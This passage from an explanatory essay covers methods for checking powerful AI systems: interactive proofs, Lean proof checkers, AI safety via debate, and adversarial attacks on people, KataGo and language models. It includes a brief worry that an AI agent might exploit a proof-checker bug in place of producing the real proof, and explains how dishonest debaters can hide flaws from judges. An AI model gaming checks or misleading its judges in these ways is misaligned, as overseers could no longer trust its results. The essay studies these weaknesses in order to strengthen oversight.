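3. The checker picks a random x from a million whole numbers. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false formula is wrong for all but at most one of these numbers. At x = 7, it gives 44 instead of 37.
4. The prover now has to defend the claim that g(7, 0) + g(7, 1) is 44, and the checker can easily work out that it is 37.

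With 100 variables, the checker removes them one at a time in this way and then evaluates the original formula once. If no variable is raised to a power above one, a lying prover goes undetected with probability at most 100 in a million.

An honest prover may still need exponential time. The bank could in principle use an interactive proof to show that no group of its bundles shares suspiciously many loans, but the standard method would take far too long. The theorem also requires an exact mathematical definition of the problem. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the theorem does not apply when the answer depends on human judgements that the checker can ask for but cannot express as a formula.

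### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematicians already check answers from powerful AI systems using methods that take little computing power. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), Thomas Hales describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Software usually does the checking because there are so many steps. In Lean, a language for writing such proofs, a small program called the *kernel* must accept every proof.

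On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independently written checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

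People could accept the result without trusting Claude or understanding the argument. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a human-readable guide to the argument, but its 265-page draft of November 22 still relied on thirteen statements it did not prove.

However, a stronger agent might exploit a bug in the checker. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some worried that an AI agent would exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof it was asked for, though Breitner has not seen one try unless someone told it to. Lean's developers recommend running several independently written checkers, which are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also wrote a checker, con-leche, and a formal proof, based on set theory, that it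 cannot accept a false proof. Con-leche was one of the checkers that accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

A proof checker cannot check whether the formal statement is the one people meant. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a short Lean version that looks right but allows zeros. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, this version is false, and Lean would reject any proof of it. A mistake that made the statement too easy to prove would be more dangerous, because Lean could then accept a proof of the wrong statement.

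Xena also examined 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026. For about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an open problem since 1960, but the code proves only one of the paper's corollaries.

This risk was small for the Riemann hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already described a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had examined that statement carefully. The Lean and Mathlib communities used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Other statements are much harder to check, such as a recent formal version of the classification of finite simple groups, which depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions.

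### Debate

Many important claims, such as that a contract is fair, have no formal statement. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI systems argue about such claims in front of a human judge. Each system gives an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Developers train both systems to win. If one recommends a holiday in Bali, the other might object that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the first might reply that an express service takes only two weeks.

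The judge doesn't have to follow every possible argument, because the debaters choose which point to dispute. Suppose Rosa claims that there are 173 primes from 1 to 1,024, when there are really 172. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and her two numbers must add up to 173. The correct numbers are 97 and 75, so at least one of hers must be wrong. Her opponent, Carl, points to a wrong one, and Rosa has to split that half in the same way. After ten halvings, they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. For numbers up to 2^1000, the debate would take 1,000 halvings.

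Irving and colleagues showed that a polynomial-time judge can use debate to settle any question in PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. Chen, Kalai and Xi explain in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) that this result, unlike IP = PSPACE, still holds when the answer depends on human judgements. But debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues consider an empirical question. In a small experiment, they had two programs compete to convince an image classifier that could see only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent.

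### Flaws that neither debater can find

Carl can catch Rosa only if he knows the correct counts. Counting the primes up to 2^1000 would take him about 2^500 steps with the best method that Irving and colleagues cite. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a similar difficulty, which they call the *obfuscated argument* problem. When they had people debate physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate.

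*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a number that is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime. The dishonest debater claims that it is, divides the possible factors into ranges, and says that each range contains no factor. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to find out which. Unlike the bank, which had to know which loans were bad, the dishonest debater doesn't need to know which claim is false.

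Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would work, because a judge could learn that finding factors is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. The physics arguments gave judges no such obvious reason for suspicion. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is false, a judge who checks ten steps at random has only a 1 percent chance of finding it. Rejecting all long arguments would not help, since honest arguments can be just as long, and a dishonest opponent can always claim that an honest one contains a flaw somewhere. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the honest debater has limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that this debater has enough power to verify.

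### Writing out the whole argument

One method is *doubly-efficient debate*, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023. One debater writes out the complete argument, the other points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater needs only polynomial time, even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument.

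In one example, an AI system reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out one study and predicts that three quarters of human raters would call that study clearly flawed. If a second system disputes the prediction, the raters decide.

This method needs a complete argument that people could check given enough time, and that a debater can write out in polynomial time. The debaters must also predict human judgements very accurately. When those judgements are uncertain, small changes in their probabilities must not greatly change the final answer. Even then, the fixed number of judgements may be impractically large. With the published constants, raters would have to judge the disputed step millions of times, although a tighter analysis might reduce this number.

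### Putting probabilities on the steps

In *prover-estimator debate*, the prover divides its claim into smaller ones, and the estimator estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one whose probability it considers too high or too low and divides only that claim further, so nobody has to write out the whole argument. The prover gains points if the estimator's later probabilities, or the human judgement at the end, show that it was right about the direction of the error.

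Suppose a dishonest prover divides the possible values of the number's smaller prime factor into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. If neither side knows which range contains it, the estimator can give each claim a probability of 90 percent. In a simplified version of the scoring, a prover who bets that this is too low gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points one time in ten, so it gains nothing on average. The estimator only has to be as uncertain as the evidence warrants, which it can do without finding the false claim.

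An honest prover can be sure of winning only if it knows the answers to all the smaller claims and its argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims cannot greatly change the probability of the main one. If two thirds of all studies show that a drug works, most would still show this even if almost a sixth of all the studies turned out to be worthless. A long mathematical proof is much less stable. If each of 1,000 steps has an independent 99.9 percent chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only 37 percent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future methods could require formal proofs for mathematical claims and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

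If an argument is unstable, an honest prover may lose, but the estimator can still keep a dishonest one from profiting on average. This guarantee applies to a set of questions as a whole, so an adversary who can choose the question may find one on which it fails. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but the procedure for constructing it requires the true answers, so nobody can run it on questions this hard. Developers would have to hope that training finds a good estimator another way. The estimator may also need a lot of computation, because the bound on its size grows exponentially with the number of smaller claims in each round. With ten claims, the bound includes a factor of 2^30, or about a billion.

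### Checking without a second debater

Chen and colleagues object that debate needs one of the AI systems to be truthful, which may be unrealistic. They show how a judge can instead check a single untrusted system, if a small share of wrong human judgements would not change the result. Suppose a result depends on 1,000 judgements, and up to 50 errors would not change it. The system would have to misreport more than 50 judgements to change the result, and a judge who checked 100 at random would have a better than 99 percent chance of catching at least one misreport. Their methods are more complicated than this example, partly because the answer to one question may determine which question comes next.

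No method of this kind can work for every computation. If one wrong judgement among 1,000 is enough to change the result, a judge who checks 100 of them at random will miss the error 90 percent of the time.

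## Experiments with adversaries trained against people and Go programs

An adversary can often keep looking for a target's rare mistakes until it finds one, unlike a judge with time for only a few checks. Several research groups have tested how well this works by training adversaries against particular targets, including online volunteers and Go programs much stronger than any person.

### Steering people's choices

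An adversary that learns by trial and error needs far more trials than people can provide. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, got around this by training theirs on a model of people:

1. Participants did a task in its ordinary form, and a neural network learned to predict each person's next choice from what had happened so far.
2. The researchers froze this network, and a second program practiced against it until it could bring about the choices it wanted.
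3. The second program then faced new participants. In two of the three tasks, the first network followed each person's choices and passed on a running summary of them.

In one task, people chose between two squares 100 times and earned a cent whenever a smiley face appeared. The adversary tried to make them prefer one square, but it had to place exactly 25 smiley faces behind each. The 157 participants picked the target square 70 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent one might expect when the rewards are equal.

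Simulations show how the adversary did this. It first rewarded the target square repeatedly until the simulated person settled on it. It then used up the other square's smiley faces in rounds when the person was unlikely to look there. Some simulated people tried the other square, found nothing, and went straight back to the target. For them, the adversary put a reward behind the other square just after they had left it.

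This experiment measured how much the adversary controlled people's choices, not how much money they lost. Anyone who always chose the same square would have earned 25 cents, whichever square it was.

Another task tested self-control. In each of 350 trials, people saw a shape and had to press the space bar if it was the common one and do nothing if it was the rare one, which came up a tenth of the time. The adversary controlled only the timing of the rare shapes and got no information about what the person was doing. People made an average of 11.7 errors against the adversary, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary placed more of the rare shapes late in the task, when people made more mistakes on them, but spread them out enough that staying alert for one short burst was not enough to catch them all.

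The third task was a ten-round trust game. Each round, a participant received 20 units of money and could invest any part of it with the adversary. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to pay back. One version of the adversary, trained to earn as much as possible, repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more from its 209 participants than a partner that repaid random amounts. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another version to make both sides' earnings equal, and it narrowed the gap between them. If someone invested 10 units, for example, it returned about a third of the resulting 30, which left both sides with about 20.

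The adversaries' methods were specific to their targets. In the two-square task, an adversary trained on Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each option's value, got it to pick the target square 73 percent of the time. The adversary trained on people got Q-learning to do so only 55 percent of the time. The model of people was also imperfect, choosing the target in simulations 76 percent of the time, six percentage points more often than real people did.

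It is unclear whether limited computation caused these errors. Returning to a square that has given rewards is sensible when nobody is arranging them, and so, often, is trusting a partner who has repaid generously. The experiments also did not test whether people would learn to resist over many sessions, as most people did when traders exploited their preference reversals.

### Images that mislead people at a glance

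An experiment with photographs gives more direct evidence about processing time. An *adversarial example* is an input designed to make a computer model err. In a well-known case, changes too small to see make a program label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether such images also mislead people.

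The researchers had no copy of a human brain to design the images on, so they altered photographs to fool ten different image-recognition networks at once, hoping that the results would also fool people. They added a layer to each network to imitate how human vision blurs away from the center of gaze. Then they showed the images to 38 people for about a fifteenth of a second each, followed by a rapid series of random patterns, and asked them to choose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog".

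Most people were less accurate on the altered photographs than on the originals. Each participant saw one or more of three kinds of image: pets, vegetables, and spiders or snakes. Counting each person once for each kind they saw, accuracy was lower in 69 of 91 cases. The alterations might have done this just by making the pictures harder to see, so Elsayed and colleagues also added each alteration to its photograph upside down. Accuracy was lower with the upright alteration than with the upside-down one in 61 of the 91 cases.

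In a further test, people had to choose between two wrong labels. For example, they might see an airplane, altered to make the networks classify it as a dog, and have to call it a cat or a dog. For all three kinds of image, people chose the label the alteration was aimed at more often than chance. However, this does not mean that anyone would call an airplane a dog without prompting. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* examined an earlier study of a different kind of adversarial image and found that people's agreement with a network's mistakes depended on which other answers they could choose.

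With unlimited time, people generally still recognized the original object. This fits the idea that errors become exploitable when an agent has too little time to process what it sees. A very brief look gives the brain little time to use its many feedback connections, and Elsayed and colleagues suggest that these may protect people who can look for longer. They also suggest that the images may have been poorly suited to fooling people with time to look, because the networks they used had no feedback connections. A better model of the brain might produce images that fool even these people. A follow-up, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, confirmed that such alterations influence people but found that they affect machines far more.

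### A weak player that beats KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround territory. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. The program also searches ahead from the current position, and Go programmers measure this search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

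Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary to beat the Go program KataGo. KataGo's network stayed the same throughout. The adversary could run the network on any position and see its output, but had no access to the numbers inside it. It used the network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas a program that trains by self-play predicts that its opponent will choose moves as it would. The adversary began by playing at random and would have lost every game against the full program, so it first practiced against old, weaker versions that KataGo's developers had published.

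The first adversary exploited the rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring system for computer Go. Training the adversary took only 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers easily fixed this by programming KataGo not to pass until passing could no longer change the result, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games.

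They repeated the attack on the patched program, with a much more serious result. The new adversary led KataGo to build a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary then surrounds the ring from outside, and KataGo misses many chances to save the ring. KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99 percent for most of the game, often detecting its mistake only one move before it lost the ring.

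Training this *cyclic adversary* took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100 graphics processor, about 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. In the games below, the adversary examined 600 positions per move and played KataGo without the patch.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
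| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million, it needs more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. Increasing the search from 4,096 to 10 million visits, about 2,400 times as much, reduced the adversary's win rate by only 25 points. With 50 games, the true rate at 10 million visits could plausibly be from 58 to 84 percent, and the difference between 82 and 72 percent may be luck.

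The adversary beats KataGo but is bad at Go and loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats. Its wins therefore reveal a specific weakness in KataGo, which would not be the case if someone beat KataGo by training a better Go program for longer. The adversary's win rate also gives a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability, which nobody can calculate exactly for a game as large as Go.

Two other programs, both superhuman, share the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but remarkable for a player that amateurs can beat.

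People did much better with the method. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then used the method without a computer's help, winning more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine free stones, a head start with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since beaten FineArt, Sai and several more programs in the same way.

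Go players had used KataGo since 2019, many of them to analyze their own games, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited this weakness before. So years of ordinary use, even by experts, are weak evidence that a system has no such flaw.

### Three defenses

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of the program's practice games from positions with these rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against a KataGo network using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 processor-days against the improved networks, and it won 47 percent of games against KataGo using 4,096 visits.

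Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defense and two others. One was a nine-round arms race. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo.

The other defense replaced the network's design. KataGo used a *convolutional* network, which combines information from small neighborhoods of the board. KataGo's main developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, which might fail for large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new Go program with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that it reaches the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

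They then trained new adversaries against each defended program. The table shows their results, along with a 27 percent figure from *Beyond the Board* (2024), an account of the same project by the research institute FAR.AI.

| Defended program | New attack | Program's visits | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
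| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the new "gift" attack, KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones for no benefit and then needs to capture one back. But a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so a group of the adversary's stones that had looked dead survives. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a signal marking the moves that the rule forbids. The adversary that found this attack took only 6 percent as much computation as its target.

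Every defense worked well against the attacks it had trained on. The December 2023 network never lost to the original adversary. In the arms race, each new version of KataGo, using 256 visits, soon won more than 95 percent of its games against the previous adversary. Tseng and colleagues conclude that stopping any fixed attack, one that does not change in response to the defense, takes few resources.

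The defenses failed because a slightly different ring could beat them. The new attacks varied the ring's size and position and the shape of the stones inside it. People find these differences trivial and can defend against all of them in much the same way, but KataGo did not apply what it had learned from one variation to the next. The adversary trained separately against the arms-race program took less than 5 percent as much computation as its target, and the one from the last round took 26 percent.

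A defender who wants to find the attacks first must also spend the computation needed to find them. In the arms race, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think attackers currently have the advantage. But because each attack took so little computation to stop once they had found it, they also think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program.

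### Go programs in 2026

KataGo's training site added strong new networks in March and April 2026, and later that year the developers released networks based on transformers. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement from a company that sells Go analysis, reports that the new design misreads complicated fights less often. Neither source reports a test against a newly trained adversary. The earlier transformer had the same weakness, so there is little reason to expect the new design to have removed it, though several more years of training on ring positions may have made it harder to exploit.

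KataGo also lost a widely reported match in July 2026, but for different reasons. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one. Shin started each game with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points, and had five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. In the deciding game, he avoided fights and protected this lead. The result shows that a superhuman program under time pressure cannot always beat the best human after giving him two stones, whereas Pelrine's trick worked even when KataGo had a nine-stone head start.

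### Computation, network design or training

Wang and colleagues expected KataGo to have weak spots because perfect play in Go is intractable. But the difficulty of calculating the position does not seem to explain why the ring attack works. People can learn to recognize the danger easily and can teach novices to avoid it, while KataGo often missed it after examining 10 million positions. More search helps less than one might expect because KataGo's network guides it. If the network rates a ring as safe, the search mostly examines other parts of the board.

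More computation did help in some of the later experiments. Against the arms-race program, the separately trained adversary's win rate fell from 81 to 4 percent when the program used eight times as much search. Better training may have made the search more useful, or this adversary may have only learned to beat a program that searched less, since the adversary from the last round still won 42 percent of games at 65,536 visits. In an online discussion of *Beyond the Board*, one commenter suggested that some of the newer attacks delay the collapse until it is too many moves away for the network to notice. This is only a guess, but if it is right, more search should reveal these attacks.

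The vision transformer's losses are good evidence that convolution was not the cause of the vulnerability, though a network's design may still affect how severe it is. *ResTNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers to help a Go program take better account of the whole board. Tseng and colleagues report that this hybrid resisted a set of ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size, but was still vulnerable. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem.

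The remaining possible cause is training, and Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play in particular. A program that plays only against itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots. If it wrongly evaluates rings as safe, neither side tries to kill one, so the games reinforce the error. In theory, idealized forms of self-play lead to an unexploitable strategy, but KataGo's training evidently did not reach one.

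*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) shows how self-play can teach a program something false. It used two small games in which a computer can determine the right result of every position, and counted the positions that a player should have lost but went on to win in self-play. The program learns from these wins that the losing positions were good, when in fact the opponent made mistakes. In one of the games, ordinary self-play failed badly, but the program succeeded when the researchers added a training signal based on the rule for perfect play. The paper treats this as a case study and does not claim to have isolated the cause.

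Some local problems in Go have exact solutions, though nobody has a rule for perfect play in the whole game. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) analyzes 83 problems that programs have solved completely, each about whether a group of stones can survive. Developers can check a network's judgements against solutions like these, rather than only against its own games. The study also describes an earlier blind spot in ELF OpenGo, which often mishandled *ladders*, a pattern that beginners learn. KataGo's developers had dealt with ladders by giving its network a hand-made input that marks them.

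But missing examples cannot be the whole explanation, because by May 2024 KataGo had practiced on ring positions for more than a year and still lost to new variants. It seems that self-play first left these positions out, and that the network then generalized too narrowly from the ones its developers added. To test this properly, researchers would have to train an equally strong program against a varied group of opponents and then attack it. Tseng and colleagues mention methods of this kind that have worked in other games, including StarCraft and Stratego, but did not try them in Go.

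KataGo shows that an agent can be far better than any human at a task and still have a weakness like this one, but it does not support the claim that an agent with limited computation must have one.

### What a frozen copy is worth

All the Go adversaries trained against a target that never changed. With a copy of the program, an attacker can lose any number of practice games without anyone noticing and can look up how the program would reply to each move. The cyclic adversary won 97 percent of its games against the program it had trained against, but at most about 6 percent against programs it had not trained against. Dezfouli and colleagues could not copy a person, so they trained their adversaries against a model built from hundreds of people's choices.

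Access to a program mattered much less once someone had found the ring attack. People used it against FineArt, whose code is not public, after learning it from games against KataGo. Keeping a program secret may therefore offer little protection if a similar program is available to practice on. The first attacker also has to make most of the effort. Discovering the ring attack took thousands of processor-days, while Pelrine could learn it from game records.

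KataGo lost to the cyclic adversary 1,000 times out of 1,000 partly because its network did not change between games. A human player who had lost a ring of stones would probably watch for the same attack in the next game. Tseng and colleagues suggest defenses that update the program while an attacker is still learning to beat it. KataGo's own updates had some of this effect. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the May 2023 network, playing without search, beat the original adversary in 94.1 percent of games.

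How well updates protect a program depends on how quickly attackers can adapt. The additional training that brought the adversary's win rate back up to 47 percent would take 100 processors less than two weeks, so developers who updated their program once a year would leave it open to attack for most of the year.

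## Shortcuts in language models and attempts to exploit them

A language model's network, like KataGo's, stays fixed between updates, so an attacker can keep trying inputs until one causes an error. But an error does not by itself benefit the attacker, and researchers know much more about language models' shortcuts than about what anyone could gain by exploiting them.

### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

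*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined the inner workings of four language models, including Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, as they did arithmetic. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any steps, and did this by combining many narrow rules. The study found no general method like the one schoolchildren learn for adding numbers of any size.

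Single neurons, the small units that make up a network, carry out these rules. When Llama3-8B subtracts 68 from 226, one neuron activates because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. Each neuron adds only a little to the score of the right answer, 158.

Four invented rules show how this can work. Suppose each rule gives one point to every number that fits it.

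| Possible answer | Between 150 and 180 | Even | Remainder 3 after dividing by 5 | Remainder 2 after dividing by 3 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 155 | Yes | No | No | Yes | 2 |
| 158 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| 168 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 3 |
| 188 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |

No single rule identifies 158, but together they do. If the first rule failed to respond to this problem, 158 would tie with 188.

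To check that the models depended on such rules, Nikankin and colleagues switched off the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on problems that fitted the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 percent, and it usually fell less on other problems. They also tested why Llama3-8B got some problems wrong. The problems it missed fitted more rules on average than the ones it solved, so a lack of rules did not explain the errors. But the rules gave slightly less total support to the right answer on the problems it missed.

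Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a similar division of labor in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, and described it in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. To add 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated that the sum was near 92. Another part computed the last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. A method like this gives the exact answer as long as the estimate is off by less than 5, but an estimate of 89 would produce 85.

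When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. So developers can't find a model's shortcuts just by asking. The model also used the same part of its network outside arithmetic. This part helped it predict that the year in a citation of volume 36 of a journal would end in 5, apparently by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this part with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. They chose these examples because the analysis had worked, and they say their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

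### Networks that learn an exact method

Some much smaller networks do learn an exact algorithm. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer network to add numbers from 0 to 112 as if on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 50 = 37 because 150 is 37 past 113.

The network turns each number into an angle, adds the angles, and compares the result with every possible answer c. Leaving out some constant weights, the score of each answer is

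score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), summed over k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

If c is correct, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so every cosine is 1 and the score is 5. For any other c, every cosine is less than 1, because 113 is prime and divides neither k nor a + b − c. With a single value of k, the correct answer would still score highest, at 1, but another answer would score 0.998. Using five values makes the difference much larger.

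The researchers trained the network on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It first memorized these and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on pairs it had never seen rose to nearly 100 percent. This did not happen when they trained without a penalty on large weights, so the training method helped determine whether the network found the general rule. Nanda and colleagues then removed the parts of the calculation that used the five values of k, and accuracy fell to chance. Removing the other parts slightly improved the network's performance.

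*Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (2024) describes a small model that learned to add five-digit numbers accurately. Its developers copied the addition circuit into a second model, which used it for both addition and subtraction.

The difference between an exact method and a collection of rules is not always sharp. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes a model that does several clock sums in parallel. To add 6 and 8, it finds that the answer is 4 on a clock with five hours, 4 on a clock with ten, and so on. Each sum, like one of the narrow rules, gives only part of the answer, but together they can identify 14. If a set of rules gives the right answer in every case, an adversary gains nothing by knowing that the model uses them.

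These results count against the idea that limited computing power forced the larger models to use unreliable rules for arithmetic, because Llama3-70B uses far more computation per answer than a one-layer network that adds exactly. Training is a more likely reason. The small network was trained on a single task with 113 numbers, while a language model learns arithmetic alongside many other things. A language model can also write out its steps or use a calculator, but Nikankin and colleagues did not allow either.

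### Whether to walk to the car wash

Language models sometimes miss the point of a question, and a calculator doesn't help with that. In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, even though the car has to be there. In a later test of 53 models, only five consistently gave the right answer.

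In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied questions of this type, in which an obvious cue points to one answer but an unstated requirement calls for another. The models seem to answer an easier question instead, whether 50 meters is a comfortable walk, as people do in Kahneman's account of attribute substitution.

To see how much the distance mattered, Li and colleagues varied it from 10 meters to 100 kilometers and measured how strongly seven models favored walking. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is close. In both cases, the models favored walking less as the distance grew, and in much the same way. The need to bring the car reduced the preference for walking by a roughly constant amount:

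preference for walking to the car wash ≈ preference for walking to the coffee shop − a constant

A model that understood the need to bring the car would recommend driving to the car wash at every distance. Six of the seven models recommended walking when the car wash was nearby and switched to driving at some distance between 200 meters and 3 kilometers. They were right at longer distances only because their preference for walking had weakened enough for the need to bring the car to outweigh it.

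The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, correctly recommended driving even to the closest car wash. It only slightly favored walking to a coffee shop 10 meters away, scoring +0.9 on a scale where positive numbers mean walking. The need to bring the car lowered its scores by about 2.5, enough to make the result negative. Its calculation worked the same way as the other models', but it got the right answer because it started with a weaker preference for walking.

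A correct answer can therefore be misleading, so Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions that differ in one fact. In one pair, replacing a couch with a lamp removes the weight problem and changes which choice is better. They asked ten models each question seven times. The table shows how often some of the models chose the option that the requirement called for, when the requirement applied and when it did not.

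| | Requirement applies (higher is better) | Requirement removed (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

Claude Opus 4.6 would rank first, with a perfect score, on a test that used only the first kind of question. It ranks fourth of the ten models when the second kind also counts, because it often applied requirements that were no longer there. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro distinguished the two situations better than the human raters did. The comparison slightly favors the raters, because the researchers kept only questions on which most of them had agreed.

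Models had the most trouble when an object had to be at the destination, as a car must be at a car wash. On a broader set of questions, 14 models answered 61.5 percent of this type correctly, compared with 82 to 93 percent of questions with other kinds of requirement. In 19 scenarios with three versions of the same cue, average accuracy rose from 70 to 84 percent as the cue became weaker. Whoever writes the description can therefore make the mistake more likely by emphasizing the cue.

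Telling the models to think more carefully had little effect. Li and colleagues tried three instructions on four models: to think step by step, to list the conditions that the goal required, and to break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 planned comparisons showed a reliable improvement. DeepSeek R1 became about 4 percentage points better at telling the two situations apart when told to break the goal into steps.

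Another instruction, to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable, made DeepSeek R1 much worse. The model's answers hardly changed when a requirement applied, but it became 31 points more likely to act on a requirement that was absent. Stating the requirement outright did help the models that had often missed it, and Llama 4 Scout improved by 16 points.

Someone could make money from either kind of error. For example, a van rental company would gain if shopping assistants recommended a van for carrying home a lamp. But no one in the experiment had anything to sell, so it does not show whether a company could cause such errors often enough to profit.

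### Easy questions that models sometimes miss

High test scores can also hide errors that an adversary has time to wait for. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

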